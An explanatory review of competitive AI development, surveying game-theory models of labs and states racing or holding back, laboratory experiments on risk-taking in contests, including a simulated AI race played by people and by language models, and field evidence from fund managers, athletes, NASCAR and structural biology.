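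A 75 percent chance of catastrophe over 18 months is equivalent to an average hazard of about 92 percent a year. That is far above any of these limits, yet the labs in Gan's model still race. One reason is that they can't respond to each other. Another is that the two models differ in who creates the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leading firm does, so it can remove all of the danger by slowing to the threshold. In Gan's model, each lab's AI is dangerous in its own right, so a lab that slows down affects only its own third of the danger.

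### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

Pacing depends on each firm being able to see when the other speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new capabilities secret for a fixed time before deploying them. Until they are deployed, these capabilities earn no money and create no danger.

When capabilities are hidden, a firm can break an understanding to pace and race unnoticed. In the example, if they stay hidden for a year, the firm will be half a unit ahead when its rival finds out. The rival then races too but never closes the gap, so the firm that cheated earns higher profits until a disaster ends them. In general, the secret lead is L(1 − g), where L is how long capabilities stay hidden.

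How much secrecy pacing can survive depends on the hazard. At 15 percent a year, pacing survives if capabilities stay hidden for no more than about four years. At 11 percent, the limit is about eight months. Below 10 percent, pacing fails even without secrecy. Above 20 percent, it can survive any amount of secrecy, because a secret lead isn't worth the danger. Secrecy matters most when the firms gain only a little from restraint.

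Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models, could work inside the firms and report on unreleased systems. Each firm would gain by accepting this if its rival did the same.

The model probably understates the problem for AI labs, which can use an unreleased AI system to speed up their own research. A year of secrecy might then produce a bigger lead than L(1 − g), and the hidden system could cause a disaster before anyone outside the lab knew it existed.

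### Waiting for a rival to go first

Fear of a disaster can also make labs more cautious than is good for them. This happens in the model by Choi and colleagues, where a firm can delay releasing its system for one period and learn from a rival's release.

Suppose the two systems are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, and there is a 20 percent chance they are unsafe. A safe system earns 100 in each of two periods, which the firms share if both are selling. Releasing an unsafe system costs 500, shared in the same way, and the firms then withdraw it. Testing for one period reveals for certain whether a system is safe.

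Each firm expects a payoff of 40 if both wait and 30 if both release early. Whether they wait depends on how much of the market a firm that releases early keeps once its rival enters.

| Early firm's share of the later market | Release early, rival waits | Wait, rival releases early | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28 | 32 | Both wait |
| 70% | 36 | 24 | Either both wait or both release early |
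| 80% | 44 | 16 | Both release early |

When the early firm keeps 80 percent, each firm releases early whatever the other does, and both end up with 30 instead of 40. When the early firm keeps 70 percent, each releases early only if it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. At 60 percent there is no race, because a firm does better by letting its rival take the risk than by also releasing early. The danger is the same in all three cases, so only the advantage of being first explains the difference in behaviour.

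Poor tests can produce the opposite problem. Suppose testing reveals nothing, the chance of an unsafe system is 25 percent, and a firm that releases early keeps 60 percent of the market. If both firms released early, each would expect to gain 12.5. But a firm expects to gain 30 if it lets its rival go first, and to lose 5 if it goes first alone. So both wait, and because they learn nothing by waiting, neither ever releases its system.

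In this example, the excess caution hurts only the firms. It might benefit society, since the firms' liability may be much smaller than the harm an unsafe system would do.

### Why two models of states disagree

Two game-theory models of competition between states seem to support opposite conclusions about whether fear can stop a race. Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND conclude that incentives will favour faster development until states find ways to coordinate. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that a state could have a selfish reason to stop developing superintelligence even if its rival carries on.

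In the RAND model, two countries choose either normal or accelerated development of AGI. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. A country that develops normally has a chance x, below one half, of beating one that accelerates. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

If its rival develops normally, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 24. If c is less than 24, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate. If c is more than 24, they have no reason to accelerate as long as neither expects the other to.

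When the rival accelerates, however, the country suffers the loss c whatever it does. Accelerating still gains it 24, so it should accelerate however large c is. In this model, a large enough c makes restraint possible only if both countries hold back.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries compete over many rounds, with AGI arriving by chance in one of them. Restraint is easier while AGI seems far away, because the countries then care more about income in the meantime. If c is 10, accelerating against a patient rival brings a net gain of 14 when AGI arrives. With a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving each year, normal development needs to earn only about 1.6 a year more than breaking away to keep both countries patient. With a 50 percent chance, it needs to earn 14 more a year. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026),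 adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each state either races or pauses to make its AI completely safe. A state that pauses can still win, but it is less likely to. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins.

Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and a racing state beats a pausing one 82 percent of the time, as their formulas imply when there is little uncertainty about the technology. Let C be the harm from a catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each does best by matching the other, which is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Above 8.9, each state should pause even if its rival is racing.

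In that last case, a state does better by pausing because its pause makes a catastrophe slightly less likely. If both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If one pauses, it still wins 18 percent of the time, and its victory is safe, so the chance falls to about 12 percent. When C is large enough, that three-point reduction in risk matters more to the state than the better odds of winning it gives up.

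The two models therefore differ mainly in how much a state can reduce the danger by holding back alone. In the RAND model, holding back alone doesn't help, because one accelerating country is enough to cause the full harm, whoever wins. It helps a little in the model by Roussel and colleagues, because only the winner's AI is dangerous. In both models, if the rival also holds back, restraint is stable when the potential harm is large enough.

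Roussel and colleagues also find that a lead changes the answer. Suppose one state would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. Their formulas then imply that this leader should pause whatever its rival does once C is above about 1.4, but that the laggard keeps racing against a pausing leader until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the danger comes from the laggard, which has a 38 percent chance of overtaking it, much as in contests over private gambles, where the leader plays safe and the laggard takes the risk.

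Neither assumption about the danger is clearly right. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might create more danger than one. If so, holding back would reduce the danger, and c would no longer cancel out. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a state that loses the race might still build its own superintelligence. Winning with a safe system would then protect a state only if that system could stop the rival from finishing an unsafe one.

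## What do laboratory experiments show?

The models so far assume that people find the choice that pays best. Laboratory experiments can test this assumption because the experimenter sets the prizes and can work out which choice the theory predicts. In each experiment below, a failed gamble hurts only the player who took it, so the results provide very little evidence about how people act when a failure could hurt everyone.

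### Paying for effort and spread

In 2014, Andersson and colleagues ran a contest at the University of Copenhagen with 237 people in fixed groups of three. The instructions compared the contest to firing an old cannon as far as possible. Players could buy effort by moving the cannon forward, which made every shot go further. They could separately buy spread by lengthening the barrel, which made both very long and very short shots more likely.

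Each player's result was equally likely to fall anywhere within 50 points of its average, and each unit of spread the player bought widened that range by one point on each side. Buying x units of either average or spread cost x²/20 crowns, so 10 units cost 5 crowns and 20 units cost 20. Every group played five rounds under each of four prize schemes, in varying order.

| Prize scheme (crowns for first, second, third) | Predicted effort | Actual effort | Predicted spread | Actual spread |
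|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all (360, 0, 0) | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Single loser (180, 180, 0) | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Small steps (150, 120, 90) | 6 | 13.8 | 0 | 3.9 |
| Large steps (210, 120, 30) | 18 | 17.3 | 0 | 4.8 |

Predicted effort depends on the gap between the first and last prizes. If nobody buys spread, one more unit of effort raises a player's chance of finishing first by about one percentage point and lowers the chance of finishing last by the same amount. With large steps, the gap is 180 crowns, so the extra unit is worth 1.8 crowns. Once a player has bought 18 units, another one also costs 1.8 crowns, so players should stop there.

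The predicted spread depends on where the second prize falls between the other two. Extra spread makes first and last place more likely and second place less likely. In the winner-take-all scheme, second place pays nothing, so a player loses nothing by making it less likely. With a single loser, second place pays as much as first, so extra spread can only reduce the expected prize. With equal steps between prizes, the possible gain and loss cancel out, so extra spread isn't worth its cost. This holds for both small and large steps, where the prize gaps are 60 and 180.

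Winner-take-all produced the most spread. Its differences from the single-loser and small-step schemes were too large to attribute to chance. Its difference from the large-step scheme was less certain and didn't hold up in a comparison of different groups at the start of the experiment.

The effect was also small. A player who buys 5.5 units of spread gets results that range over 111 points, about 3 percent more than the 107.6 points under the single-loser scheme. The theory predicts a range 20 percent wider.

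### Why the prizes changed so little

Andersson and colleagues call the behaviour inertia, meaning that people responded to the prizes less than the model predicts. Average effort was about 17 in three of the four schemes. That matches the prediction for two of them, but the match may be a coincidence, since people also chose about 17 in the third, where the prediction was 30.

Part of the inertia probably comes from mistakes. Participants couldn't buy less than zero spread, so when zero was the best choice, every mistake raised the average. People who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning bought less spread in every scheme except winner-take-all, the only one in which buying it made sense.

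As players gained practice over the five rounds, spread fell in every scheme except winner-take-all, and effort in the small-step scheme fell towards the low level predicted for it. A longer experiment might therefore have found a larger difference between the schemes. The predictions also assume that players care only about their average earnings, which may not be true.

The players had no strong preference for the schemes that should have paid them best. If everyone followed the theory, each would keep an average of about 118 crowns after costs under the small-steps scheme and 70 under winner-take-all. But when players ranked the schemes, 29 percent put the single-loser scheme first, 23 percent small steps and 22 percent winner-take-all.

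### Gambling to avoid work

In Hvide's model, two equal players both gamble so that they can work less. *On the Choice of Risk and Effort in Tournaments* (Nieken, 2010) tested this prediction with pairs of players. Each player first chose whether luck would have a large or small effect on their own result. Both then saw the overall level of luck and decided how hard to work.

The players worked less when luck mattered more, but they didn't learn to choose the riskier option. According to Andersson and colleagues, about half were still not choosing it after 27 rounds.

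The players also seemed to adjust their effort to their own choice of risk but not to their rival's. This would make gambling less rewarding. In the earlier example with spreads of 1 and 4, a player who switches to the wider spread gains 0.44 if the rival responds by working less, but only 0.22 if the rival works as hard as before. A player whose rival never works less also has less chance of discovering why the gamble is worthwhile.

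The Copenhagen experiment found little evidence that gambling replaces effort. Individual participants tended to buy less effort when they bought more spread, but only in the single-loser scheme. Participants who bought more effort than others also bought more spread. Andersson and colleagues suggest that a desire to win may drive both. If so, an organiser who excluded the gamblers might also lose the hardest workers.

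### More rivals and fewer winners

Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The Effect of Competition on Risk Taking in Contests*, found that a sharper contest increased risk-taking among eight players but not between two. Each of the 178 participants had 100 boxes of chips and chose how many to open. Green chips helped to win a prize of 1,000 tokens, but the single red chip destroyed all the player's green ones and cost 50 tokens. Someone who opened 40 boxes therefore had a 40 percent chance of losing all their green chips.

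One rule made a player's chance of winning proportional to their number of green chips. The other gave the prize to whoever had the most. A proportional chance of the prize is worth the same on average as a proportional share of it, so the first rule works much like a flatter reward with the same total.

| Players | Rule | Predicted boxes opened | Actual boxes opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Proportional chance | 25 | 36 |
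| 2 | Most chips wins | 45 | 38 |
| 8 | Proportional chance | 38 | 35 |
| 8 | Most chips wins | 61 | 51 |

Giving the prize to whoever had the most chips raised the average number of boxes opened by almost half in groups of eight players. There were only six groups under each rule, but the difference was much larger than the usual variation between groups. With two players, the winner-take-all rule made no clear difference, although the theory predicts a large one.

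Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016), in *Risk-taking in tournaments*, also found that people take more risk when a smaller proportion of contestants win, which agrees with the theory of contests with several winners. However, people in the study relied on simple rules of thumb instead of working out what their rivals would do.

People also gamble in contests where gambling can't help them. *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015) reports an experiment in which 192 students started each of 15 rounds with 100 tokens. They could bet any number of them in a lottery with a 20 percent chance of paying back four times the bet. Whoever finished with the most tokens won a cash prize.

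With four contestants, the best strategy is to bet nothing. If nobody bets, each contestant wins a quarter of the time, but someone who bets alone wins only when the lottery pays out, which is a fifth of the time. With six contestants, betting alone would be worthwhile, because each would win only a sixth of the time if nobody bet.

The students bet an average of 17.8 tokens with two contestants and 36.7 with four. The prize also doubled, from 50 to 100 kroner, to keep average earnings the same. The larger prize may explain part of the increase, although neither change made betting a better choice.

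When Eriksen and Kvaløy told groups of four how many tokens each round's winner had, the average bet rose to 50.5. Someone who bets nothing and wins has 100 tokens, while a lucky gambler may have 300 or more. The students therefore saw the successful gambles but not the failed ones, and they bet more after a high winning total. AI companies may likewise see more of their rivals' successes than their failures, since a successful model is usually easier to see than a failed training run.

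### Who gambles during a contest

The prediction that laggards take more risk than leaders is fairly accurate in laboratory experiments. In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) studied two players who each simultaneously chose a safe or a risky strategy. In their model, the choice depends on the size of any lead and on how strongly the outcomes of the risky strategies are correlated. If the risky strategies always succeed or fail together, the leader wants to copy the laggard, as in Cabral's model. The participants mostly behaved as the model predicts.

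In *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012) had 120 students compete in groups of three over nine rounds. In each round, each student could stake up to 100 tokens on a lottery with a one-in-three chance of winning 2.5 times the stake. The student with the most tokens at the end won 600 kroner, and the other two got nothing from the contest.

When students could change their stake every round, leaders staked an average of 47 tokens and those behind staked 68. Other students had to keep the same stake for three rounds at a time. In their last three rounds, leaders again staked less, 55 tokens compared with 77 for those behind. Leaders staked more in the middle three rounds, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

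Another 160 students played the same lottery without a contest and earned money for every token. Those who could change their stake every round staked an average of 49 tokens, compared with 60 in the contest. Those who had to keep the same stake for three rounds staked 59, compared with 55 in the contest. The winner-take-all prize therefore increased risk-taking only among students who could adjust their stake after each result. The size of this difference is uncertain, because the statistical tests treat each student's nine decisions as if nine different people had made them.

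### A race between two imaginary AI companies

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put pairs of people in charge of rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 participants recruited online. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the rival did.

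The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The company ahead at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and the loser got no prize. The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, choosing Unsafe in half the rounds under a 60 percent cap meant a 30 percent risk.

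The results supported neither of the two main hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered before collecting the data. People chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time under both the 60 percent cap and the 90 percent cap, although the researchers had expected a lower rate under the 90 percent cap. People's choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how often they chose Unsafe in the race, although the researchers had expected them to.

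They added the 10 percent cap later, and the rate under it was higher, at 64 percent. But 69 percent of participants under the 10 percent cap were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent under the 60 percent cap. In analyses that adjust for nationality and other differences, the cap has no clear effect.

Even a high cap didn't make people safer, perhaps because it penalizes frequent Unsafe choices when a player may need only one to win. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the cap is 90 percent and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 tokens, including half of the prize. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step and earns about 99 tokens on average, even with a 10 percent risk of a setback.

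When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data, the clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In their fullest analysis, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would choose Unsafe next by about 1.8. In the type of analysis they had registered in advance, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the figure was about 1.3 and could be due to chance.

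The evidence that falling behind makes people choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, players who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just chosen Safe, but this result is barely statistically significant. It loses significance if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead appear slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

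This experiment can't show whether a larger prize gap leads to more risk, because the winner's prize was always 100 and the loser's always zero. It also can't show how people respond to a shared catastrophe, because a rival's Unsafe choices could threaten a player's earnings only by making that player more likely to lose the prize. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both limits.

### The same race played by language models

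An August 2026 version of the race used AI language models as players. *Humans Are More Diverse* compares seven of them with the human participants over the first five rounds. The share of Unsafe choices was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models. The human average was 56 percent, but people varied much more than repeated runs of most of the models did.

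Adding rivals had no consistent effect. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. The payments in each round changed with the number of players, so even a clear trend would have been hard to attribute to the added rivals.

The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. Changing the personality they assigned to a model from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points.

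It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this most fully on an eighth, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected earnings correctly only 17 percent of the time. The stronger models may have done better. Still, a change of personality can switch a model from almost always safe to almost always unsafe, so its choices are poor evidence of how a company would respond to a prize.

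### How much of the predicted effect appears?

The table compares the changes that theory predicts with those that the experiments found.

| Experiment | What changed | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andersson and colleagues | From a single loser to winner-take-all | 10 more units of spread | 1.7 more |
| Spadoni and Potters, two players | From a proportional chance to most chips wins | 20 more boxes | 1 more |
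| Spadoni and Potters, eight players | From a proportional chance to most chips wins | 23 more boxes | 16 more |
| Eriksen and Kvaløy | From two contestants to four | No change in bets | 19 more tokens |
| Fernández Domingos and Han | From a 60 percent cap to a 90 percent cap | 96 points fewer Unsafe choices | No change |

The last prediction comes from a version of Fernández Domingos and Han's model in which players strongly favour whatever pays best. The model matches the data better only if its players respond weakly to their earnings and often choose at random.

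The first three rows come closest to testing whether dividing the same total reward more evenly reduces gambling. All three effects are in the predicted direction, but about 17, 7 and 70 percent of the predicted size. The laboratory evidence therefore supports the claim that winner-take-all prizes increase spread when there are at least three competitors, though often by much less than the models predict. The evidence is too weak to say whether they do so when there are only two.

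Participants in the experiments also took many risks that the prize doesn't explain. They paid to make their results more variable when this was a waste of money, and they bet when betting lowered their chance of winning. Dividing the prize more evenly would probably not remove this kind of risk-taking, and a researcher who studied only winner-take-all contests could wrongly attribute all of it to the prize.

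AI companies might follow the theory more closely than students do, since they have far more money at stake and can pay people to study the problem. But practice doesn't always bring players closer to the theory. Nieken's players had 27 rounds to discover the advantage of gambling, and many never did. In the Eriksen and Kvaløy experiment that displayed the winner's total, the students who never bet zero raised their average bet from 67 tokens in the first five rounds to 81 in the last five. A frontier lab trains far fewer leading models than these students played rounds, and its rivals and methods change each time, so it has fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.

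## What do real tournaments show?

Laboratory players compete for a few hundred crowns at most, while fund managers, athletes and scientists compete for their careers. But real contests are harder to study because nobody sets their prizes at random. If people take more risks where prizes are larger, the larger prizes may be the reason, or the organisers may have had to offer more money because the contest was already dangerous.

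Investment funds, companies and most sports provide evidence about spread. A failed gamble there mainly hurts the competitors themselves or their investors. Motor racing and scientific research also provide some evidence about harm to others, because a reckless driver can hit other cars and a careless experiment can waste other scientists' time.

### Fund managers who are behind at mid-year

A mutual fund invests the public's money and charges a percentage of it as a fee, so it earns more when it attracts more money. Gürtler and colleagues note that the inflow of money to a fund tends to be a convex function of its return relative to other funds. Suppose a fund would gain 5 million by matching the market, gain 40 million by beating it by ten percentage points, and lose 5 million by trailing it by ten. A strategy with an even chance of beating or trailing the market by ten points would bring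 in 17.5 million on average, more than three times as much as matching it.

Chevalier and Ellison (1997) estimated how inflows depend on returns, then compared funds' holdings in September and December. The funds changed the riskiness of their portfolios in the direction that the inflows rewarded. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) studied 334 growth funds between 1976 and 1991 and found that funds doing badly at mid-year raised their volatility more in the second half than funds doing well. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, cite both papers as evidence that funds become more volatile after a poor first half.

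Brown and colleagues estimated volatility from monthly returns, which gave them only six data points per half-year. When Busse (2001) repeated the comparison with daily returns, the pattern disappeared. Busse attributed the earlier result to a bias in the monthly estimates.

The pattern may also depend on whether managers fear for their jobs. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009) found that managers who were behind at mid-year raised their risk relative to the leaders when jobs were fairly safe, but lowered it when dismissal was a serious danger. A manager who finishes slightly below average will probably keep the job, while one who finishes far below may lose it. The simplest models leave out this difference, which is why they make gambling look so attractive.

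Losing fund managers probably gamble in some years and not in others. A study that averaged over both kinds of year could find no effect, even if managers responded strongly in each. All of these studies compare leaders with laggards rather than large prize gaps with small ones.

### Executives competing for promotion

Two studies compare companies whose executives compete for larger and smaller prizes. Kini and Williams (2012) measured the difference in pay between a company's chief executive and its next layer of managers, who are competing for the top job. Companies with a larger gap had riskier results, borrowed more and spent more on research. Coles, Li and Wang (2018) looked at a prize outside the company, the difference between a chief executive's pay and that of the highest-paid chief executive among similar firms. They also found more risk where the gap was larger.

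Risk could instead be causing the pay gap, since a company in a volatile business may have to pay more to attract a chief executive. Both teams try to rule this out with instrumental variables. This method needs a factor that changes the pay gap but has no other connection with the company's risk. Pay at unrelated companies in the same city might qualify, because it affects what a chief executive can demand. The researcher then uses only the part of the gap that this factor predicts.

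The method fails if pay and risk are connected in some other way. For example, a local boom could raise executives' pay across the city and also lead companies to take on riskier projects. Two different pay gaps give similar results, which is reassuring, but this evidence is weaker than an experiment in which researchers assign the prizes.

### Athletes close behind the leaders

Weightlifters announce the weight before each attempt, so researchers can see both the risk an athlete chose and the result. Genakos and Pagliero used 41,550 observations from the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each athlete has three attempts at each of two kinds of lift, and only the heaviest successful lift of each kind counts. Attempting a heavier weight is a bigger gamble because success adds more to the score but is less likely.

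Athletes' ranks change often during a competition. An athlete's best and worst ranks are about six places apart on average, so Genakos and Pagliero could compare the same person's choices at different ranks on the same day.

| Place before the attempt | Extra weight attempted, compared with first place |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.40 kg |
| 3rd | 0.50 kg |
| 4th | 0.74 kg |
| 6th | 0.89 kg |
| 10th | 0.77 kg |
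| 13th | 0.56 kg |

The largest steps are between first and second place and between third and fourth, where the medals end. Athletes below 17th place do not differ clearly from the leader. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. A second method, which accounts for how an athlete's place depends on earlier attempts, roughly doubles the effect in sixth place to at least 1.8 kg, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next.

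Athletes at the bottom don't gamble the most. One reason may be that no weight they could lift would win a medal. In the simplest theory they should gamble most, because a competitor who is sure to lose should take any gamble at all.

An athlete may also choose a weight because it is just enough to pass the next rival. Genakos and Pagliero controlled for the distance to nearby rivals, and their main results hardly changed.

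An athlete attempting to lift a given weight is at least 10 percent more likely to succeed from sixth place than from first. Genakos and Pagliero think pressure is the most likely explanation, because leaders have a strong incentive to try hard.

Research on other sports has also found that laggards take more risk. Genakos and Pagliero cite Grund and Gürtler (2005), who found that losing football teams are more likely to make a risky substitution. In more recent data, a rival close behind also leads lifters to attempt heavier weights, so being ahead doesn't always make people cautious.

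Close competition can also make athletes hurry. In biathlon, skiers stop to shoot at five targets, and they shoot less accurately after skiing hard. Gürtler and colleagues measured how fast professionals skied the last stretch before their final round of shooting. Athletes skied faster when they had more rivals just ahead or behind, and those who skied faster missed more targets.

Gürtler and colleagues also surveyed the athletes about their attitudes to risk. Those who liked risk skied faster, which suggests that speed is a reasonable measure of risk-taking, but differences in attitude did not explain the effect of close rivals. However, skiers in a group may pull each other along, which would raise their speed without any decision to take a risk. The penalty for a missed target also falls only on the skier who missed it.

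### Crashes in motor racing

Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, tested whether larger prize gaps make drivers more likely to take risks that cause wrecks. They studied 28 races from the 1990 season of NASCAR, an American stock-car series. They defined the prize gap as the average prize for the top 20 finishers minus the average for everyone else, and it ranged from about $8,000 to $22,000. They measured danger by the number of caution laps, when all the drivers slow down while crews clear debris from the track.

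Overall, they found no relationship between the gap and the number of caution laps, which averaged nearly 40 per race. They then split the races at a gap of about $14,200, one standard deviation above the average. Above that level, each extra $1,000 was associated with about 4.5 more caution laps. Below it, each extra $1,000 was associated with about 5.5 fewer.

The increase is based on at most three of the 28 races. Becker and Huselid mention that the other 25 had gaps between $8,000 and $13,000, which is not above the dividing line. The increase could also be due to chance.

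The study left out a 29th race, Daytona, because its prize money was so much larger than any other race's. Including it made the effects on caution laps considerably weaker. The study suggests that drivers care about Daytona for its prestige, so the money matters less. That may be right, but the result still depends on excluding the race that should have shown it most clearly.

The decrease in caution laps at smaller gaps is also uncertain, though plausible. A driver who crashes will probably lose the prize, so a larger prize gives drivers a reason to avoid crashes as well as a reason to take risks. A lab that would lose its own prize in a shared catastrophe has the same two incentives.

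Race organisers may also set prizes with crashes in mind. Azevedo and Crooker, in *Exploring the Incentive Structure of NASCAR Events*, report that prizes differ less between finishing places in NASCAR than in other sports such as golf, and that economists have attributed this to the high cost of accidents. If organisers keep prize gaps small where crashes would be worst, a comparison between races could make large gaps look safer than they are.

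There is better evidence that a larger prize gap makes drivers go faster. Becker and Huselid found that drivers performed better when the gap was larger, but their measure combines a driver's finishing position with the speed of the winning car. Drivers can't all finish higher, so most of the effect must come from the winning car's speed, which depends partly on the track.

Humphreys and Frick (2019), in *Prize Structure and Performance*, studied a much larger sample of 1,114 NASCAR races between 1975 and 2009. Races with larger differences between prizes had higher average speeds, even when they controlled for track length and the numbers of entrants and caution laps. But because they controlled for caution laps, their result doesn't show whether larger prize gaps also cause more crashes.

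Becker and Huselid also tested whether the share of the prize money going to the top finishers affects performance. They found no clear effect after controlling for the prize gap in dollars. This agrees with Lazear and Rosen's model, in which contestants respond to the gap itself.

Close rivals seem to affect crashes more clearly than prize gaps do. Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, estimated drivers' chances of crashing in NASCAR's Winston Cup between 1990 and 2003. Drivers crashed more often when rivals below them were close to overtaking them in the rankings. Rivals just above them had a smaller effect. The effect of rivals below was greatest when the rankings changed little from race to race, perhaps because a lost place was then harder to win back.

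Drivers who are close in the rankings probably drive at similar speeds, so they may meet more often on the track and collide without taking any extra risk. But this would apply equally to rivals ranked above and below a driver, so it can't easily explain why those below matter more.

Formula One shows a similar pattern. Greve summarises a study by Piezunka, Lee, Haynes and Bothner (2018), which used data from 732 races between 1970 and 2014. Drivers of similar age collided especially often if they also had similar status. They also collided especially often when both were high in the standings late in the season. A single place is worth more then, so this result comes closer to testing the effect of a larger prize gap. Here too, the collisions could arise because drivers with similar results are likely to be near each other on the track, though it is hard to see why this would make their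 ages matter.

Crashes have therefore been linked to close rivalry in two racing series, but the evidence linking them to prize gaps comes from a few races in one season. A crash also differs from a shared catastrophe because the race usually continues and somebody still collects the full prize.

### Rushed work in structural biology

Scientific research is a closer match for the choice between speed and care. A team that publishes first gets more credit, but may have to stop before the work is as good as it could be. Patents raise a similar concern. A review in Jotwell, a legal journal, explains that it has been hard to measure whether such races lower quality.

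Structural biology makes this easier. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein. It estimated how important each protein looked in advance from details such as its species and the number of earlier papers about it, then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of estimated importance with those at the 10th.

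When scientists at universities and companies worked on an important protein, they were about 60 percent more likely to face a rival team. They also finished about two and a half months sooner, and their structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which affects difficulty, because important proteins may be harder to work with. This reduced the quality difference by only about a tenth. They also compared different projects by the same senior scientist, in case careless scientists choose the most important proteins. The quality difference was then about 0.5 standard deviations, but the difference in time could have been due to chance.

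Their best test uses structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose task was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups published only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they had less to gain from being first. If important proteins are simply harder, these groups should have done worse on them by as much as everyone else did.

| Who did the work | Time spent on important proteins, compared with less important ones | Quality of the structures, in standard deviations |
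|---|---|---|
| Universities and companies | 2.5 months less | 0.65 lower |
| Structural-genomics groups | 2 months more | 0.26 lower |

The groups with less to gain from being first took longer over important proteins, and the quality of their structures fell much less than other groups' did. The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations. If quality follows a bell curve, that would move a structure from the middle of the ranking to about the 35th percentile.

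Nobody assigned scientists to these groups at random, and the structural-genomics groups had larger teams and worked on simpler proteins. Still, this comparison comes closer than the others to testing the effect of the prize gap, because the two kinds of team gain different amounts by finishing first.

In another test, Hill and Stein compared human proteins with those of other species, because human proteins attract more competition. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and the results imply that this made projects about two months shorter and quality about 0.2 standard deviations lower. These estimates are valid only if competition is the only reason the quality of human protein structures differs from that of other species. If anything, human proteins are slightly less complex, which should have made their structures better.

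*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that the winners of these races receive more attention than the losers, but that the races are not winner-take-all. A team that loses is only 2.6 percent less likely to publish its work. A prize gap well short of winner-take-all may therefore be enough to make scientists rush.

But competition for credit doesn't always bring results out sooner. Measured from data collection, the structural-genomics groups released their structures about a year earlier than other scientists, most of whom wait until they have drafted a paper. A race for credit can therefore lead a team to hurry its work but withhold the result for longer.

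### Do other scientists rush too?

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they asked structural biologists to imagine a project. They told a random group that a rival was probably working on the same thing, and told the rest that a rival was unlikely. Among the 309 people who answered, those told to expect a rival planned to spend 11 months on the project, compared with 17 months for the others.

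The scientists who expected a rival planned only about 3 percent fewer quality checks overall, although they cut the most substantial ones, such as repeating key experiments, by 5 to 10 percent. Much of the time saved may therefore come from longer hours or a less ambitious project. If so, a shorter schedule alone is not good evidence of carelessness.

The same survey went to scientists in other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology, and 8,237 people answered in all. Expecting a rival shortened the planned time in every field and reduced the planned checks in nearly all. But fewer than one in ten of those contacted replied, and those who did were describing what they would do in an imaginary situation. Some may not have wanted to admit to cutting corners.

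The evidence from actual research is narrower. Brown and Ramaswamy (2007) had already found that structures in leading general journals tended to be of lower quality than those in more specialised ones, possibly because reviewers at general journals are less able to judge them. Hill and Stein found a similar fall in quality among papers in the same journal, so reviewers can't be the whole explanation. Both results come from structural biology, and only the survey extends the finding to other fields.

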